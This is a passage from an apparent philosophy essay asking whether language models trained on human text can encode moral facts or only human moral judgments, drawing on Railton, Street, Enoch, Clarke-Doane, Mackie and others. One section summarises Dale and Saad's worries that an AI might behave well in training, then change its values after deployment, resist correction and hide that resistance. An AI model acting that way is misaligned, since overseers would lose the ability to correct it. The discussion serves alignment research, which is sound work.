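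The result shows that models agree more about images people find beautiful, but not that beauty causes the agreement. Beautiful photographs may have sharper focus, simpler composition and a clearer subject, any of which could make them easier to represent consistently. Rusnak's control for object class would not remove such differences. He also grants that people tend to photograph and upload what looks good to them, and that human intentions shape every part of a deep learning system. Shared human taste could therefore have influenced even the model that saw no captions. To run the same study on morality, researchers would need people to say which acts were wrong, and greater agreement among models about those acts would fit g as well as f.

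Some AI alignment researchers have suggested a more direct test of naturalism. They would build an artificial scientist that learns about the world by forming and testing theories, then inspect its knowledge. Finding something like "pain is bad" would support naturalism, while finding nothing moral, or only a summary of human preferences, would count against it. A second system could then choose its goals based on what the first had learned, and might come to value conscious beings for their own sake.

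Both steps are weak. If the scientist had learned from human writing, it would represent "pain is bad" because people write it. If it had never read any, it could represent pain as a state that animals try to escape, and adding "bad" would not improve its predictions. The second system would also have to care about what it knew to be good, and Railton, himself a moral naturalist, denies that every rational agent must.

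### Whether the non-moral facts do all the work

The most common objection is that suffering, exclusion and resentment are enough to explain revolts. If so, a model that already encodes these gains nothing by also encoding injustice.

Railton answers that the same reasoning would also rule out explanations in chemistry. An atom's physical properties determine its valence (its capacity to combine with other atoms), yet chemists still explain reactions by valence. Reducing valence to physics confirmed that it was real. In his view, injustice consists in facts such as exclusion, so it is not an additional cause. If so, a model that encodes how far a society discounts people's interests has already encoded injustice.

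The reply works only if the model computes that overall quantity, not just its components. Valence is useful because chemists have a detailed theory of what atoms with a given valence will do. Railton has only the outline of such a theory for interests, and calls his own historical accounts "impossibly sketchy". Hunger, exclusion and the strength of the police might predict revolts just as well without being combined into one measure.

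The measure that best predicts reform may also not be the moral one. Railton's definition of rightness counts everyone's interests equally, but unrest depends on who is able to cause it. A mildly aggrieved group with money and weapons can exert more pressure than a badly treated group that cannot organise. The best single predictor of reform may therefore be interests weighted by power. Railton recognises that children and future generations cannot mobilise, and says we must look at how other people come to include them in their own interests. Harman's cat cannot mobilise either. A good model would probably represent harm and power separately, since they vary separately, but it would not need to add up the harms with equal weights to fit the historical record.

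Resentment raises a different problem, because people may rebel only after they judge that someone has wronged them. If so, their judgments screen off the injustice, and Harman's picture still holds as long as J includes the judgments of the oppressed. Railton blocks this by claiming that discontent comes before the judgment, and he cites work by social historians in support. But he also notes that much unrest begins when people lose entitlements that custom had given them. In those cases a model could predict the revolt from g alone, because the rulers had broken the accepted rules.

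### Which natural property wrongness is

Even naturalists disagree about what wrongness consists in. It could be needless suffering, damage to Boyd's cluster or a failure to count interests equally. These overlap heavily, and a model could encode all of them. Railton concedes that his historical patterns are too coarse to separate his theory from close rivals, such as one that measures a person's good by pleasure, or one that counts the distribution of benefits as well as their total. More history of the same kind would not obviously help, because slavery was wrong on all of these theories.

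An older version of this worry comes from G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that for any natural property, such as promoting human welfare, we can always ask whether something that has it is good. He concluded that because the question stays open, goodness cannot be that property. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* sets out the reply from Boyd and others that a definition can be discovered rather than drawn from the meaning of a word. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. This shows that goodness could be a natural property, but not which one. Boyd thinks that research into human needs will gradually settle much of the question, and that some cases have no answer, just as some animals fall between two species.

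### Encoding the property without treating it as wrongness

Suppose that injustice is the discounting of people's interests, and that a model encodes it accurately but uses it only to forecast strikes and revolts, as a secret police force would. We might hesitate to say that the model represents injustice, rather than just a useful measure of who is likely to cause trouble.

Borrowing from Hume, Railton describes a knave who has no interest in being just but uses the category of justice to analyse society. The knave's schemes depend on distinguishing people who really are just from those who only have a reputation for it. He knows his own attitude is unjust but doesn't care. Railton thinks the knave understands justice perfectly well, because understanding it does not require caring about it. By that standard, a model's indifference would not stop it from representing moral facts.

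The knave, however, also knows that the property he is tracking is justice. A model might measure discounted interests without linking that measure to its use of the words "just" and "wrong", which could follow community opinion instead. On Boyd's theory of reference, the link would depend on whether the property helps to regulate the model's use of those words. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment challenges the idea that such regulation could settle what a moral word means. Without the link, a model could forecast unrest in a society that everyone approves of and still say, when asked, that the society is not unjust.

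## The view that moral facts are reached by reasoning, as sums are

Moral non-naturalists agree with Harman that wrongness causes nothing, including our moral judgments. They still think we know a good deal about right and wrong. David Enoch, one of the main recent defenders of this position, calls his version Robust Realism. Björnsson and Francén Olinder describe it in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* as the view that there are objective and irreducibly normative truths, including moral ones, and that our moral judgments represent them. Derek Parfit defended a similar view.

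Mathematics is the usual model for knowledge of this kind. Numbers don't cause anything, yet we know by adding that 47 + 38 is 85. Justin Clarke-Doane's *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) quotes G. E. Moore's version of the comparison. Someone who mistakenly adds 5 and 7 to get 25 will then get 34 for 5 + 7 + 9. Moore thought that people who disagree in ethics have often made similar mistakes, and that the only difference is that ethics is so intricate that it is much harder to convince anyone of the mistake.

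If Moore was right, a language model might reach moral facts in the same way. Its training text includes arguments as well as verdicts. Moral status is a function of the natural facts, M = f(N), and a good model encodes many of those facts. It would only have to compute f from them, so moral facts would not need to affect it. But we still need a reason to think that training would lead a model to compute f rather than some other function.

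### Splitting practice into truth and error

The best reason for this view comes from arithmetic. There are 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a corpus contains people's answers to these sums, and 5% of the answers are wrong. Most of the mistakes are of a few common kinds. Someone working out 47 + 38 may forget to carry the ten and write 75, or miscount by one and write 84 or 86.

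A model could predict these answers from a table. With one right answer and ten common wrong ones for each of the 10,000 sums, the table needs 110,000 entries. The model could also add the two numbers and then apply ten adjustments, such as "subtract ten" or "add one", that work in much the same way for every sum. Both methods can reach the same loss on sums the model has seen. If the slips are spread evenly over the ten forms, that loss is about 0.314 nats per answer, compared with 5.29 for giving the 199 possible totals equal probability. But adding takes far less space and works for new sums. If the training text contains only 3,000 of the sums, the table has no entries for the other 7,000.

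We would therefore expect the compact predictor to compute the true sum and then model the slips. It would do this even though sums cause nothing, because the writers followed a procedure that usually yields the sum, so the shortest description of what they wrote includes it. This depends on the writers usually getting it right. If they all always forgot to carry, the shortest description would be addition without carrying, and the model would not need to compute the true sum.

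The moral version splits the judgment function in the same way:

g(s, c) = f(s), corrected by e(s, c)

Here s is a situation, c is a community, and e is an error term that gives the cases in which the community's verdict departs from the moral facts. A model has reason to encode f if

L(f) + L(e) < L(g)

where L(f) and L(e) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of f and e, and L(g) is the length of the shortest description of g that does not go through f. Departures from f therefore have to be structured, and simple enough that f and the departures together take less space than g does on its own.

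The forty communities' common verdicts on 1,000 acts, plus 5% of exceptions, took 3,000 entries to store. Suppose f condemns 100 acts that most of these communities accept because they harm only outsiders. A model that stored f instead of the common verdicts would need 5,600 exceptions, for a total of 6,600 entries. A single rule, that communities ignore harm to outsiders, would remove most of those exceptions but only bring the total back to about 3,000. For f to take fewer entries than the common verdicts, it would have to come from a short principle, such as "it is wrong to do serious harm without a good enough reason", that replaces the thousand separate entries.

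Even then, "it is wrong to do serious harm to members of the group without a good enough reason" is about as short, and it gives the common verdicts directly. A realist can reply that different communities count different people as members, so the most economical model has one principle and a variable for who counts. On this view f is the setting at which everyone counts. It seems plausible to me that a good model would learn this, but it would not need to represent that setting as the correct one. That setting would be one among others, and perhaps one that no community in the data has used.

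### Whether moral disagreement looks like slips

Some moral errors look like slips. A woman accuses her neighbour of stealing a bicycle, then learns that the neighbour owns it and withdraws the accusation. Landlords probably judge deductions from deposits more kindly than tenants do, and a model could describe much of that bias with one rule about self-interest. In both cases we can say what went wrong without relying on a disputed moral principle.

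People who slip in a sum accept the correction when they check their work, but some moral disagreements are not settled this way. The planters of colonial Virginia did not change their minds about slavery when critics challenged them, and opponents in the dispute over abortion have no agreed method of checking. The 5% figure also matters, because if half of the communities gave one verdict and half the other, we could not tell from the data which half had slipped.

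Moore's example suggests an answer. The person who gets 34 adds 25 and 9 correctly, so the whole error lies in one early step. Communities might likewise reason well from a few bad premises, such as the belief that some people are natural slaves. A model could then learn a shared way of reasoning and a short list of premises for each community, which would be very compact. But a model could do this equally well if none of the premises were true, which is a problem for the realist. It would encode which conclusions follow from which premises, and g would specify which community holds which premises.

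Statisticians can sometimes recover a hidden truth from several judges who err independently, but communities have copied one another's moral views for thousands of years. Researchers have also tried to separate truth from error in networks trained on synthetic truthful and untruthful speakers, but they knew the truth in advance.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The factoring argument assumes that human moral judgments are mostly right, or at least that their errors are departures from something right. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists cannot explain why this would be so. She defines realism as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

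Her first premise is that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. Creatures who saw danger as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People in very different cultures accept that we have reason to protect our own lives, that we owe more to our children than to strangers, and that we should repay help. Street thinks selection influenced our considered judgments indirectly, by shaping basic tendencies that we share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's pull towards helping those who have groomed it. She suggests that if we had evolved like lions, we might not condemn a male for killing another male's offspring. She is sceptical of the details of this story but thinks the outline is secure enough to support her argument.

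Realists must then say whether selection had any relation to the evaluative truth. If it had none, Street says, forming evaluative judgments under its influence was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might have arrived, but only by luck, so most of our evaluative judgments would probably be wrong. Reflection could not correct them, because we can only test some evaluative judgments against others, and selection has influenced all of them.

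Selection may instead have favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account, and quotes Parfit's suggestion that natural selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgments spread because they led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce. The judgment that we should help those who help us, for example, connects a circumstance to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street thinks this account is simpler, clearer and better at explaining why we make these judgments and not others, and it does not need the judgments to be true.

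### Third-factor replies

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that the strongest form of the challenge is to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, explains, we usually account for a correlation by showing that one set of facts makes up the other or causes it. A robust realist cannot use either explanation. Enoch's alternative is a third factor that is responsible for both sides of the correlation, which he calls a pre-established harmony. In outline:

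1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive.
3. Our ancestors therefore came to value things that really were good, although the goodness did not cause their beliefs and their beliefs did not make the things good.

If this is right, the influences that shaped our starting values happened to push them toward the moral facts. Those values were therefore roughly accurate, and reflection can build on them.

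*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* lists Wielenberg, Brosnan and Skarsaune alongside Enoch as users of such accounts, and notes that they all assume a substantive moral claim and use it to show that our moral beliefs are reliable. Critics think this begs the question. Street imagines creatures who evolved like social insects and valued their own survival only when it helped the community. They could start from "the good of the community is all that matters", observe that selection had led them to believe it, and conclude that their moral beliefs were reliable too.

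Defenders can answer that every test of reliability has to start from some assumption, since we cannot check our eyesight without looking at something. That seems a fair defence for someone already confident that survival is good. It helps less in finding out whether a model has learned moral facts, because the tester would first have to choose the correct starting values.

### The dilemma for a training process

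Training a model resembles natural selection in some ways, since it keeps changes that make the model better at predicting human text. If the model's moral outputs match the moral facts, something ought to explain the match, and the two options are much the same as Street's. Either training has no relation to moral truth and the match is luck, or it has one and we need to explain how rewarding a model for predicting human text leads it to moral truth.

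For g, the tracking account is correct, because training directly rewards accuracy about what people say. Any match with f has to come through people. Suppose a model agrees with human verdicts in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and human verdicts agree with the moral facts in 80%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model is right in 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of cases. Better imitation could raise this to at most 80%.

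Enoch's reply applies to models in part. If survival is good and selection led people to value it, models trained on people's writing will inherit an accurate belief that it is good. They will also inherit any false moral beliefs that selection produced. On Street's account, selection explains why we think we owe more to our children than to strangers, and it would have produced that belief whether or not it was true.

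To do better than its sources, a model has to separate f from e and answer with f alone. This is easy in arithmetic because the most common answer to each sum is the right one, so a model that always gives its most probable answer makes almost no mistakes. But in morality, as with the forty communities, the most common verdict keeps any bias that most people share, and training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for removing that bias.

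The factoring argument gives the realist a reply to Street's objection that realism is less simple than the adaptive link account because it adds independent moral truths. If f plus a short error term were the most compact description of human verdicts, including f would make the account simpler. Nobody has shown that it is, and Street's list of common judgments points to a different compact description, based on what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

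### What debunking arguments mean for alignment

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what arguments like Street's imply for the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that highly capable AI systems act on appropriate values. Debunking arguments combine a causal claim, that natural selection shaped some of our values, with an epistemic claim, that selection does not track moral truth, to support the conclusion that those values are unjustified. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

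Some of these arguments target particular values, such as our views about retribution or our preference for our own species, while others target all of morality. Dale and Saad accept that it is extremely controversial whether the arguments are sound. They argue that this matters less than we might expect, because even an unsound argument can lower our confidence in our values or lead an AI system to change its own.

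In the most ambitious version of the argument, our values are so thoroughly mistaken that we cannot guess what to align AI with. Dale and Saad argue that we could not avoid this problem by instructing a system to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is itself a normative judgment, which the argument also undermines. They think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible, but that narrower ones would still change which values we should choose, or whose preferences we should count.

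Debunking arguments also raise technical problems. A system might behave well in training and then change its values when it first meets such an argument after deployment. Developers could try to remove the argument's premises from the training data, but large datasets repeat them in many forms, and a capable system could notice the gap and infer that somebody had hidden a good argument. A system taught to respond to some debunking arguments may also generalise badly. After learning to give up favouritism towards our own species because it comes from tribal instincts, it might also give up the belief that friends and family matter.

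Dale and Saad examine four ways of training aligned systems:

- Imitation learning copies observed behaviour. Experts disagree about debunking arguments, often state their views imprecisely, and have probably written too little about them to train a large model.
- Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour, so that a system can pursue those goals with abilities that people lack. It has the same shortage of agreed data.
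- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on people's comparisons of its outputs. It works well when judging is easier than doing, as with backflips, but Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to rely in a high-stakes case on how an ordinary adult responds to a debunking argument.
- Iterated amplification and distillation splits a hard task among copies of a model and trains the model on the combined result. Copies could check whether an argument is valid, but its plausibility depends on questions in ethics, epistemology and philosophy of science that nobody has a standard way of separating.

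All four could work for sums, where we have plenty of agreed answers and anyone can check a step. They face a problem in moral philosophy, which has neither agreed answers in such number nor steps that anyone can check. This is also the main weakness in comparing moral disagreement to slips in arithmetic.

The first option Dale and Saad leave open is to add corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the system's mistakes. Developers could, for example, train it to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. They warn that many values would give a system reason to resist correction, and that punishing visible resistance may teach it to hide its resistance. They prefer a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. They think wrongly changing a system's values is usually more dangerous than failing to change them, so they want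 the parliament's mistakes to be mostly failures to act.

In the toy example, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to form a parliament of a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. They give the members fabricated evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that premature death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing one person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no. I think convergence is a problem for this proposal because it relies on different members falling for different arguments, and systems trained on similar data may fall for the same ones. Passing would also be weak evidence that any member had found a moral fact, because nearly everyone who wrote the training data would have voted no.

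### How far morality is like mathematics

The comparison with sums would be much less useful to realists if debunking arguments threatened morality but not mathematics. Richard Joyce, another proponent of debunking arguments, thinks they don't threaten mathematics, because we cannot explain why it was useful to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that it is true. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane tests this with an example in which one creature believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and another believes that 1 + 1 = 0. If there is one lion to the left of the bushes and one to the right, the second creature is more likely to walk out and get eaten.

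Clarke-Doane replies that "1 + 1 = 2" is a claim about numbers, while whether the creature survives depends on a logical truth about lions. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, there are exactly two lions. We can state this without referring to numbers, so the explanation does not assume that arithmetic is true. Critics object that a truth about lions cannot explain why the belief is useful in general. A more general logical principle could, though many philosophers find our knowledge of such principles as puzzling as our knowledge of numbers. Clarke-Doane concludes that debunking arguments undermine our mathematical beliefs if they undermine our moral ones. This helps the realist, because anyone who trusts arithmetic needs a further reason to dismiss moral facts that cause nothing.

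Clarke-Doane also considers whether a debunking argument could undermine a belief by showing that it is not safe, meaning that we could easily have been wrong. But basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been false. If selection more or less compelled us to hold our basic moral beliefs, we could not easily have held others, so any that are true would be safe. He claims only that the debunker's evidence gives us no reason to deny that selection did this. He leaves open whether an argument could undermine beliefs in some other way.

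Convergence between models gives us something like what epistemologists call safety. If ten separately trained models give the same moral verdicts, those verdicts are not an accident of one training run. But if we trained the same ten on slaveholders' letters and sermons, they would presumably converge on different verdicts. The verdicts they agree on are stable only while the corpus stays roughly the same.

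Clarke-Doane's other conclusion is worse for the analogy. He argues in the précis that many mathematical questions do not need a unique answer. Geometers accept geometries in which the parallel postulate holds and others in which it fails, and he thinks we can treat the axiom of choice, a disputed principle about sets, in the same way. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) makes an exception for arithmetic, so 47 + 38 has one true answer. If morality were like set theory, a model might encode several consistent moral systems and which communities use each, and that would be a model of g. The factoring argument needs morality to be like arithmetic in particular, and the parity between moral and mathematical knowledge does not establish this.

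When we have to decide what to do, though, we cannot accept two incompatible answers. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that practical questions are objective in this sense, but that only anti-realism about them can explain why. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" is his term for another property. We could know all the facts about both properties and still have to decide which to act on. A realist might answer that asking what to do just is asking what we ought to do, so nothing remains to decide. Clarke-Doane replies that if this is a factual claim, it has a twin as well, and if it expresses a commitment, then a commitment, not a fact, has settled the matter. Even if he is right, a model could still encode f, because his argument concerns whether knowing f would be enough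 for us, or the model, to decide how to act.

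## The views on which there is nothing beyond human practice to represent

On some anti-realist theories, a model with a perfect copy of the judgment function g has learned everything there is to learn about morality. On others, people can be wrong about morality even though it depends on them, so a perfect record of their judgments leaves something out.

### Error theory

*Ethics* (Mackie, 1977) argues that there are no objective values, so people have to make morality rather than discover it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) sets out Mackie's two main arguments. The argument from relativity starts from the claim that disagreements about values persist between cultures in a way that disagreements about physics do not. The argument from queerness is that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect them.

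Mackie thought that ordinary speakers believe in objective values that don't exist, which makes their moral claims false. This view is called error theory, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this standard reading of him. According to The New York Review of Books, he held that studying moral language can at best reveal what its users believe, which may be false. A model that predicted moral language perfectly would therefore encode the belief in objective values along with everything else people think. If Mackie is right, the model would not be missing any moral facts, because none exist.

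Mackie also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher R. M. Hare. Imagine two worlds, one with objective values and one without, whose inhabitants care about exactly the same things. Hare could see no real difference between them. Mackie replied that something backs up people's concerns in the first world but not in the second. Either way, the inhabitants would write the same text, so a model trained on it could not show which world the text came from.

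Mackie did not want to abolish morality, which he regarded as a device with a function, and he sketched a moral system of his own. A model of every existing morality would not settle which one we should adopt, but on his view that is a decision for us, so the model has not missed a fact.

### Relativism

Harman, who made the argument about the burning cat, defended a different position in a 1975 article, "Moral Relativism Defended", which later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). He compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison class. Harman thinks that an act is likewise wrong only relative to an agreement. A group has an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend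 to as well, even if nobody has ever stated them. He treats the moral "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M)

This means roughly that D is the course of action that agent A has the best reasons to take, given the considerations C and A's motivating attitudes M. Harman imagines a contented employee of a firm of murderers who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him. But Harman thinks it misuses language to say that he ought not to kill his next victim, because our moral considerations don't motivate him.

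If Harman is right, a model should track a separate standard for each community. A perfect model of moral practice would contain all of these standards, because each community's agreement is part of its practice. It would still have to distinguish each community's standard from its verdicts. Suppose villagers agree to share a well equally, then condemn a farmer for taking extra water when the well had actually leaked. The function g returns "wrong" because the villagers condemned him, but he did nothing wrong by their own agreement.

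The 1975 theory covers judgments about what a particular person ought to have done, but not the judgment that an institution is unjust. Harman also neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. The theory therefore leaves open whether slavery in Virginia was unjust. According to the encyclopedia article *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, he holds that a moral demand applies to people who accept it and to people who reject it only out of ignorance. To apply that condition, a model would need to represent what people would accept if they were better informed, as well as what they accept now.

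### Constructivism and idealised judgment

Sharon Street, whose Darwinian dilemma targets realism, is a constructivist. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) develop this into a theory of what "ought" means, on which claims about what we ought to do are true because of our practical commitments as agents.

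People can therefore be mistaken by their own standards. Suppose a landlord thinks nobody should profit from a lie, but also thinks he may invent damage to keep a deposit. A model of his judgments would record both. If he is more deeply committed to the first judgment than to the second, on Street's view he has good reason to return the money, whatever he says. The model would contain the premises for this conclusion, but would infer it only if doing so helped predict what he says next.

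Since a person's reasons depend on their starting values, Street has to allow that a perfectly consistent Caligula could have reason to torture people. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* objects that Street's theory is a kind of relativism, and that it leaves people less room to be mistaken than it seems to. Less room for error would also mean a smaller gap between what people judge and what is true for them.

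Other theories put moral truth further from actual judgment by tying it to what someone in a better position would think. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines what everyone involved is feeling, has no personal stake, stays calm and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. David Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Michael Smith defines what is desirable by what we would want if we were fully rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes a similar view, on which we ought to accept the principles that agents would endorse after idealised deliberation.

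All of these theories define morality by human responses, so they need no moral facts wholly beyond us. But the responses they use are the judgments people would make under idealised conditions, while g covers only people's actual judgments. On these theories the moral function f is an idealised version of g, so a model could get g exactly right without computing f.

### One judgment in three stages

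Imagine a headmaster a century ago who canes a boy for lying. We can treat his judgment of the act as a function h of his factual beliefs b and moral principles p.

1. **The judgment as made, h(b, p).** He believes that caning makes boys more honest, and his principle is that adults may hurt a child only if it does the child good. He judges the caning permissible.

2. **The judgment after a factual error is corrected, h(b\*, p).** He checks the school's records and finds that the boys he canes go on lying as often as before. With the same principle and the corrected beliefs b\*, he judges the caning wrong.

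3. **The judgment after long reflection, h(b\*, p\*).** Over several years he reads, argues with colleagues and talks to former pupils, and his principles change to p\*. He asks whether caning would be acceptable if it did work, and realises that he would never let an employer cane a clerk, even to make the clerk more honest. He might conclude that nobody should beat anyone for their own good. He might decide instead that his old principle was too soft, because liars deserve to suffer whether or not it improves them. The caning would then be permissible after all.

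An accurate record of moral practice at the time contains only the first of these judgments. A realist would add a fourth question, whether the headmaster's final view is correct. On the idealising theories, that view cannot be wrong if he has reflected well enough.

### Whether the record contains the later stages

A model of actual practice would contain a good deal of information about the second stage. To predict the verdicts of many writers with different beliefs and principles, it has to learn something like h, and later research on punishment could supply the facts that the headmaster lacked.

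The model could still go wrong by assuming that people who disagree about the facts are otherwise alike. Suppose the corpus contains 20 headmasters who doubt that caning improves anyone. Sixteen cane anyway because they think liars deserve it. The other four share our headmaster's principle, and all four condemn caning. If the model considered only whether headmasters believe caning works, it would predict an 80% chance that he will still approve once he learns the truth. If it also considered his principle, it would correctly predict that he will change his mind. Training gives some reward for making this distinction, because people in the corpus do sometimes learn new facts and write about the result.

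The third stage is much harder. The corpus contains memoirs, letters and debates in which people change their principles, so a model could learn how reflection usually goes and simulate more of it, but small mistakes would add up. If the headmaster's reflection takes 50 steps and the model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, it has a 36% chance of getting them all right (0.98^50 ≈ 0.364). These mistakes might not matter if different paths of reflection tend to lead to the same verdict. But if the verdict depends on which colleague the headmaster happens to talk to first, an early mistake could change it. How well a model could predict idealised judgment therefore depends partly on whether idealisation has a single answer.

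No amount of text would completely settle this, because none of its writers had all the relevant facts and unlimited time to think. Even if the text did contain enough information, training a model to predict what people wrote would do little to make it work out the answer.

### When different idealisations give different answers

The idealising theories may lead to different judgments of the headmaster. Firth's observer has no personal stake and vividly imagines the boy's pain. Street's scrutiny starts from the headmaster's own values, which may include a strong belief that liars deserve to suffer. Firth's observer might therefore condemn the caning, while the headmaster's approval of it survives Street's scrutiny.

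The same kind of idealisation can also give different people different answers. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, discusses an early proposal by Richard Brandt that "It would be wrong to do X" means that if I were normal, impartial and fully informed, I would feel obliged not to do X. On this proposal, if one person says that abortion is wrong and another says that it isn't, each is making a claim about their own idealised self, and both claims could be true. They would then not be disagreeing with each other, although they clearly seem to be.

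What follows from such a split depends on the theory:

- Smith expects fully rational people to want the same things for the same circumstances. If they would not, his theory implies that there are no moral facts, which is close to Mackie's conclusion.
- On Firth's definition, an act is wrong only if any ideal observer would disapprove of it, so an act that divides ideal observers is not wrong. If "right" also requires them all to agree, it is not right either.
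- Lewis allows that idealised responses might vary between populations, in which case what counts as a value depends on who "we" are.
- Street expects different people to have different reasons, because their starting values differ.

A split would be a problem for anyone who hoped that a converged model had found the one idealised judgment. Ten models might agree about the headmaster's final view only because they had learned from the same memoirs. Someone would still have to choose between Firth's procedure and Street's, or decide which arguments the headmaster should hear first. A model could predict which choice most philosophers would make, but on a relativist view there may be no further fact that makes that choice correct.

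### What we do when we call a judgment true

Expressivists think it is a mistake to look for facts that match moral judgments. Simon Blackburn thinks that to judge kicking dogs for fun wrong is mainly to disapprove of it. Allan Gibbard thinks it is closer to having a plan about how to act and feel. Blackburn calls his view quasi-realism because he thinks expressivists can still say nearly everything realists say about moral truth.

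They can say, for example, that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. When we say this, we imagine a world of people who enjoy kicking dogs, and we disapprove of what they do by our present attitudes. This preserves the distinction between what people judge to be wrong and what is wrong, without relying on an independent fact. Blackburn also answers Street's dilemma from this position. Since we think happiness is better than misery, he argues, we can say that evolution led us to the truth on this point.

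On this view, saying it is true that caning is wrong is likewise just saying that caning is wrong, and so condemning it. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman raises a version of this point as an objection to his own relativism. Calling a judgment right seems to mean agreeing with it, so a relativist who calls two conflicting judgments right seems to disagree with himself.

This affects how we should understand the question of whether a model tracks what is right. Suppose two engineers know everything about a network, including its weights, its training data and what it would output in any situation. They agree that it encodes a feature that separates the acts it calls wrong from the rest, and that caning is among the acts it calls wrong. One engineer thinks caning is wrong, so she says that in this case the model tracks what is wrong. The other thinks caning is fine, so he says that it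 does not. They disagree about caning, not about the network, so more interpretability research would not resolve their disagreement.

The question is only partly moral, because the engineers still had to find out what the model encodes and how it sorts the cases. But nobody can fully answer it without taking a view on which acts are wrong. If this seems to let anyone certify a model that agrees with them, expressivists can reply that we also disapprove of our own carelessness and prejudice, so we have reason to worry when a model that has absorbed more evidence and more points of view than we have disagrees with us. That reply brings back something like idealised judgment, but as a standard we endorse, not as a definition of "wrong".

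For an expressivist, a model with a perfect copy of g would have every fact about who disapproves of what, but that would not make it disapprove of anything. Disapproval is an attitude, and the model could not acquire one just by making its record of other people's attitudes more accurate.

### Human values as learned associations

One writer on AI with a background in neuroscience has proposed a detailed account of values as part of moral practice, but warns that it is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. On this account the cortex, like a language model, learns by predicting its input, much of which is language. A child hears people praise, blame and justify one another, and develops concepts such as fairness in their world model because these help to predict this talk. A separate learning system, driven by reward, then attaches positive or negative value to those concepts.

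On this view, value concepts have nothing beyond human practice to be right about. The writer compares moral philosophers who look for one coherent moral system to linguists who hope to find a perfect grammar for every quirk of a language. He thinks values are messy but compressible, so models trained on similar text should form similar value concepts, and better ones as they improve. He thinks learning these concepts is probably the easiest part of the alignment problem, and that getting a system to act on them is harder.

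If he is right, a perfect model of moral practice would leave out no moral facts. But his account also describes a way people can acquire values that they would not keep. If people already approve of one idea and keep hearing a second mentioned alongside it, the second moves closer to the first in their learned space of concepts and gains some of its approval, even if the two have no logical connection. He thinks this is how most propaganda works, and how unrelated opinions are bundled into ideologies. A model that learns which things occur together would learn these associations too, and it would be accurate as a record of what people judge. But a voter who discovers that she supported a tariff only because posters always paired it with the word "freedom" may stop supporting it. Her earlier judgment looks like the headmaster's first one, and we cannot tell from a model's accuracy about g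 which other judgments people would also abandon.

The same writer hopes that developers can train AI systems on the values people profess, without the drives that make people fall short of them, so that the systems resemble us at our best. But developers would first have to decide which professed values are best.

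## What makes an internal state about wrongness rather than about being judged wrong

Realists and anti-realists could agree on every number inside a model and still disagree about what the numbers represent. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations, W, that is high for acts people condemn and low for acts they accept. W might represent that an act is wrong, or only that people judge it wrong. Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that convergence between models cannot settle this kind of question. Alignment scores measure how closely the similarities between inputs in one model vary with those in another, and this covariance does not determine what either model represents. If researchers found W in ten separately trained models, they still would not know which of the two it represents.

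### Why correlation leaves the content open

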